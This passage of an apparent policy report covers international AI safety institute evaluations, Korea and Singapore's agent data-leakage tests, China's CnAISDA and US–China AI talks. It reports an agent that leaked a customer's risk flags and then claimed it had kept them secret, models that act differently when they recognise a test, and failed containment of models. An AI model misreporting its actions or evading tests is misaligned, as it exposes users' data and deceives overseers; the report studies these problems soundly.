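Singapore's and Korea's first results were far apart. In Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), which covers 660 runs, the best of three models did everything correctly and safely in about 40% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. The institutes then revised the test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) covers the new version, which had twelve tasks and three agents. The rate of full success, meaning both correct and safe, ranged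 from 16.7% to 58.3% in Singapore's runs and from 15% to 35% in Korea's. On the six tasks Singapore had designed, the best agent's rate was 58.3% with Singapore's software and 35% with Korea's.

The agents' rankings varied less than their scores. In both versions, the two institutes ranked the agents in the same order for full success on a given set of tasks, but they disagreed about which agent was best at just completing the tasks. This suggests that an agent test can compare models fairly well but still be a poor basis for a statement such as "this agent is safe 58% of the time".

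The scenarios also showed that an agent can complete its task and still leak data. In one, a customer pressed the agent for supplier details it was not allowed to share. Two of the agents completed every run of this task correctly with Singapore's software, but none of those runs was fully safe. In a refund case, an agent reasoned that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, revealed them, and then reported that it had kept them secret. Evaluators therefore have to check what an agent sent rather than rely on its own account.

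The AI judge did much better in the revised test. In January it had disagreed with people on 18% of the safety criteria they checked. By June it agreed with them on 99.3% of all criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Baek and colleagues attribute the improvement to narrow, factual criteria. The judge had to decide whether an email contained an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it contained "sensitive information". But the institutes had already worded criteria this way where they could in January, and they also changed the models and tasks, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. The method is also laborious, because someone has to write 5 to 15 criteria for every task.

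### Who ran the models

Korea and Singapore could compare results because each ran the test itself. Fewer members have run the tests themselves in the Network's own exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. The table summarizes its findings.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
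|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Contributed to analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not documented | Co-led and ran models | Annotation and analysis |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not documented | New benchmark, annotation | Ran models |
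| South Korea | Not documented | Translation, annotation | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not documented | Contributed to analysis | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Translation, annotation | Translation, annotation |
| Kenya | Not documented | Annotation and analysis | New tasks, annotation |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built most of the marking tools. Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises, when its researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and marked them by its own rules. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

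Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation is different from having authority over it. Kenya could add a risk that matters in Kenya, but nothing on record shows that it could repeat the test or decide what counted as a failure. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

The evidence for this has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Members may have had roles that no report mentions. The documents also cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative, though national income is a poor explanation because Canada is in this group. The paper defines independence partly as the ability to run tests, so its finding that members without that ability lack independence is partly true by definition.

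There was also a practical reason to let one institute run everything. The pilot had shown how easily three separate set-ups produce three different scores, and the second exercise's main lesson on efficiency was to use the same tools throughout. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but a flaw in the lead institute's set-up then affects everyone's results, and nobody has a second score to check against. For example, the AI judges were least reliable in Kiswahili and two Indian languages, and Kenya had no control over how they worked. The Korea–Singapore design takes more resources but would expose more of these flaws.

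The United States, which helped lead the pilot, took no part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues looked for a fourth exercise but had found none by October 2026.

### From exercises to guidance

Since the third exercise, the Network has mostly produced written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the Network's February 2026 list of eight agreed practices, which came out of the San Diego meeting. Evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, match the set-up to that purpose, check transcripts for faults, and report uncertainty. They should describe each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures. Ten governments had not previously agreed on these practices in writing,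 though the practices themselves are unsurprising after the three exercises.

The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money, time and staff are short
- what to publish and what to withhold
- how flexible a template for reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, and not only the model inside it

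More detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments, and covers tests marked by a program or an AI judge. It recommends checking automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

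Its advice on comparability, which would have helped with the pilot's reading test, is that marking should always be the same for every model but prompting can vary with the purpose. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should tune the prompt for that model, as the Americans did, while those who want to know whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another should keep the prompt the same.

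The guidance omits much, including the testing of safeguards and agents, the subjects of the second and third exercises. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it will have a sound score but no agreed way to decide whether that score is worrying.

Individual members published papers on some of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of these papers. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision a test will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. In its paper on testing whole systems, Singapore recommends using realistic test environments and marking results with a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and people.

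The Canadian institute examined what evaluators should publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, including about the exact version and settings of the model. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, such as questions about making weapons or methods that defeat safeguards. It also recommends withholding part of any test set, because developers' models may otherwise learn the answers in training. There is still disagreement about how large that part should be.

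The members' reports do not fully meet this standard. The report on the second exercise names the two models tested but does not show which scores belong to which model, and the report on the third does not name its models. Korea and Singapore did not name theirs either in June 2026, four months after the Network agreed that others should be able to replicate results. Anonymity may make developers less defensive, and it suits exercises about method. But outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unnamed model, and governments cannot use the results to decide whether to use a particular agent.

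The members next plan to agree on best practice for agents. This will be harder than the July guidance, since Korea and Singapore worked closely together for months and still got results 23 percentage points apart on the same agent and tasks.

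## How does China's association differ, and why is it outside the Network?

China is not a member of the Network, though members can test Chinese open-weight models without its help, as the UK institute has done. China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight institutions that represents China in talks with foreign institutes. Several of these institutions test AI models, but as of 2025 the association itself apparently did not, and it had no known staff or budget of its own.

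### A coalition launched in Paris

CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who heads the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the event. In the institute's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers call the association "China's equivalent to the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" and say it represents China in dialogue with such institutes around the world.

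The Chinese name translates more closely as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that safety comes first in the English name and development in the Chinese one, which may suit the two audiences. It also suggests that the founders may have preferred "association" in English to avoid confusion with the International Network. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security (DigiChina, *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, 2025), so the name covers more than foreign readers may assume.

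The association's members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two state-linked research bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The association is centered at Tsinghua and uses the university's address and phone number.

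Singer and colleagues trace the association to the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where China signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A small group of Chinese experts with connections in government and abroad then worked toward a Chinese counterpart to the new British and American institutes. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and some observers expected an institute to follow. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. With a coalition, the government did not have to choose one of them, although a municipal institute in Beijing and a similar group in Shanghai are not on the member list.

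The best-known figures are Xue, who advises China's cabinet, Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Fu publicised the launch in a newspaper article, though the association's website does not list her. Yao and Xue have signed international statements about extreme risks from AI. Yao has also warned of these risks at home, telling a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

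Fu wrote that the association has government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers, reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. But the researchers could not establish exactly how the association relates to the government or which ministry supports it.

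### What the association does and what its members do

Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as representing China abroad and, less prominently, advising the government at home. A document that CnAISDA presented in Paris proposes the United Nations as the central forum for AI governance, with safety institutes sharing best practices and discussing common risks. It also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, though it gives no figures for them. The Network's statement on risk assessment contains no similar proposal.

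Three members do the testing: CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory. Some of their tests look for output that the government considers harmful to China's image, and others look for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model can help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

In the best-documented example, from July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step but judges Chinese testing far less developed than American and British work. The shared software should make the two sides' results easier to compare, though the Network's first exercise showed that institutes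 can get different scores even on the same benchmark.

CnAISDA's structure most resembles that of the French and Canadian institutes, which also draw on existing bodies. But the Canadian institute and the much larger UK institute belong to government departments and have their own funding. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The association's account of its most recent Shanghai event, in July 2026, also gives no staff or budget figures.

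The association also has no known power over developers. Most Network members lack such power too, but in China the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, already checks models before release. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* describes its content security tests. Chinese rules on generative AI have focused on politically sensitive content, so these tests may do little to identify a model that is good at hacking.

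### A serious channel, a front or a stopgap

The association's leaders are the best evidence that it is a serious channel for safety experts. They warned about catastrophic risks before they had an official body to represent, sometimes to Chinese audiences. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed the risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

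A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association organised a closed evening meeting on testing, standards and international cooperation at the same conference. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including people from the British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations to the conference. It does not specify whether any of them worked for those countries' institutes.

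Yao told the meeting that trust depends on "open methodologies, shared standards, and reproducible evaluations", a statement that would fit in one of the Network's own papers. He also presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. These presentations are signs of technical work in 2026, but the organisers credit the benchmarks to the Tsinghua team and describe no test or standard issued by the association.

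A more sceptical reading is that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front with little power at home. The party called for a system of supervision in 2024, but the result was a platform for international engagement. Its record with companies also supports this reading. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. When CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, DeepSeek was not among the signatories. AI Frontiers adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the separate international commitments from the Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

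CnAISDA might also be a stopgap. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang announced the government's support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, which could take over much of China's AI diplomacy. But AI Frontiers links the proposed organisation to China's effort to spread AI use around the world, while CnAISDA exists to talk to safety institutes. CnAISDA was still doing so a year after Li's announcement and promised to continue. It is more likely to lose attention than to disappear. The main diplomatic news from the 2026 conference was that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, as Asia Times reported.

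The first two readings are compatible, and together they fit the evidence best. The experts appear to mean what they say about catastrophic risk, and the government gets to take part in international discussions without having to restrict its developers. Singer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Evidence of the association's influence within China would be stronger if a Chinese developer delayed or changed a model because of a member's test.

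### Why China is outside the Network

The reasons China is outside the Network are only partly documented. Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China did not join the statement that led to the Network. It had no national institute when the Network first met that November, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings. DigiChina concluded that the lack of an institute was at least part of the reason for China's absence.

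DigiChina reports the other explanations for China's absence as speculation. Bureaucratic friction may have delayed a Chinese institute, or the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Chinese officials may also have feared embarrassment if they announced an institute and were then not invited.

The lack of an institute cannot fully explain China's absence from the Network. Kenya was a founding member though it may not have a comparable institute either, and China has had a counterpart since February 2025 but remains outside. Neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues mention an application from CnAISDA or a refusal by the Network, so China may never have asked to join. The US centre's stated aims in the Network include countering "authoritarian influence", so politics is probably the larger obstacle now, but that is an inference from American statements.

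### Whether to work with China

The case for cooperation has become stronger as Chinese models have improved. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best of them about 3% behind American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without cooperation from the developer or the Chinese government, foreign institutes can test the open-weight models only after release, when the developer can no longer recall downloaded copies.

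Both countries also face the same technical problems. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on loss-of-control risks and on models that behave differently once they recognise a test. The Network encountered such behaviour in its third exercise. He also asked how to build test environments that can contain a model, which American developers failed to do at least twice in 2026.

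Security is the main argument against cooperation. Singer and colleagues report that US policymakers worry about inadvertently improving China's dual-use (civilian and military) capabilities. A test for weapons knowledge, for example, can also show a developer how to draw that knowledge out of a model. CnAISDA's membership adds to the worry because one of its members, CCID, also offers testing services to the military industry. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage contact, though it does not forbid conversation.

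Trust is also a problem. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A foreign institute also cannot easily tell whether a Chinese evaluator is free to publish unfavorable results about a national champion. Institutes that depend on developers' goodwill raise the same doubt, but CnAISDA's unclear relationship with the government makes it harder to resolve.

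These objections are strong for weapons tests and unreleased models, but much weaker for methods the Network publishes anyway, such as its guidance on automated marking. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on red teaming, so cooperation does not require membership. A Network member and the Shanghai laboratory could each run the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and compare scores, as Korea and Singapore did with their agents. That would reveal little of military value and would show whether the two sides can rely on each other's measurements. Full membership would be riskier for the Network because it might drive the United States away.

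### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have also agreed to talk directly about AI. They met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, but direct engagement on AI safety then stopped for two years. In May 2026, President Trump visited Beijing and agreed with President Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue, as the newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

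The first session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, with Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on the American side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

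After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The governments also used different names for the dialogue. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

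US-China talks came closest to the Network's work in November. Before a further summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on his remarks mentions neither an exchange on testing nor the dialogue session the governments had promised for November. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

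These accounts name officials from finance and trade, and none gives a role to CnAISDA or the US centre. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, thought China's finance ministry might help lead the country's delegation because it had an early role in setting up the talks, although it has little to do with AI policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a related problem in both countries, where different people often hold the authority and the expertise in testing models.

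An exchange on pre-release testing would need technical experts, and both the US centre and CnAISDA's members employ them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with genuine technical experts, and they cite the stalled Geneva meeting as a warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
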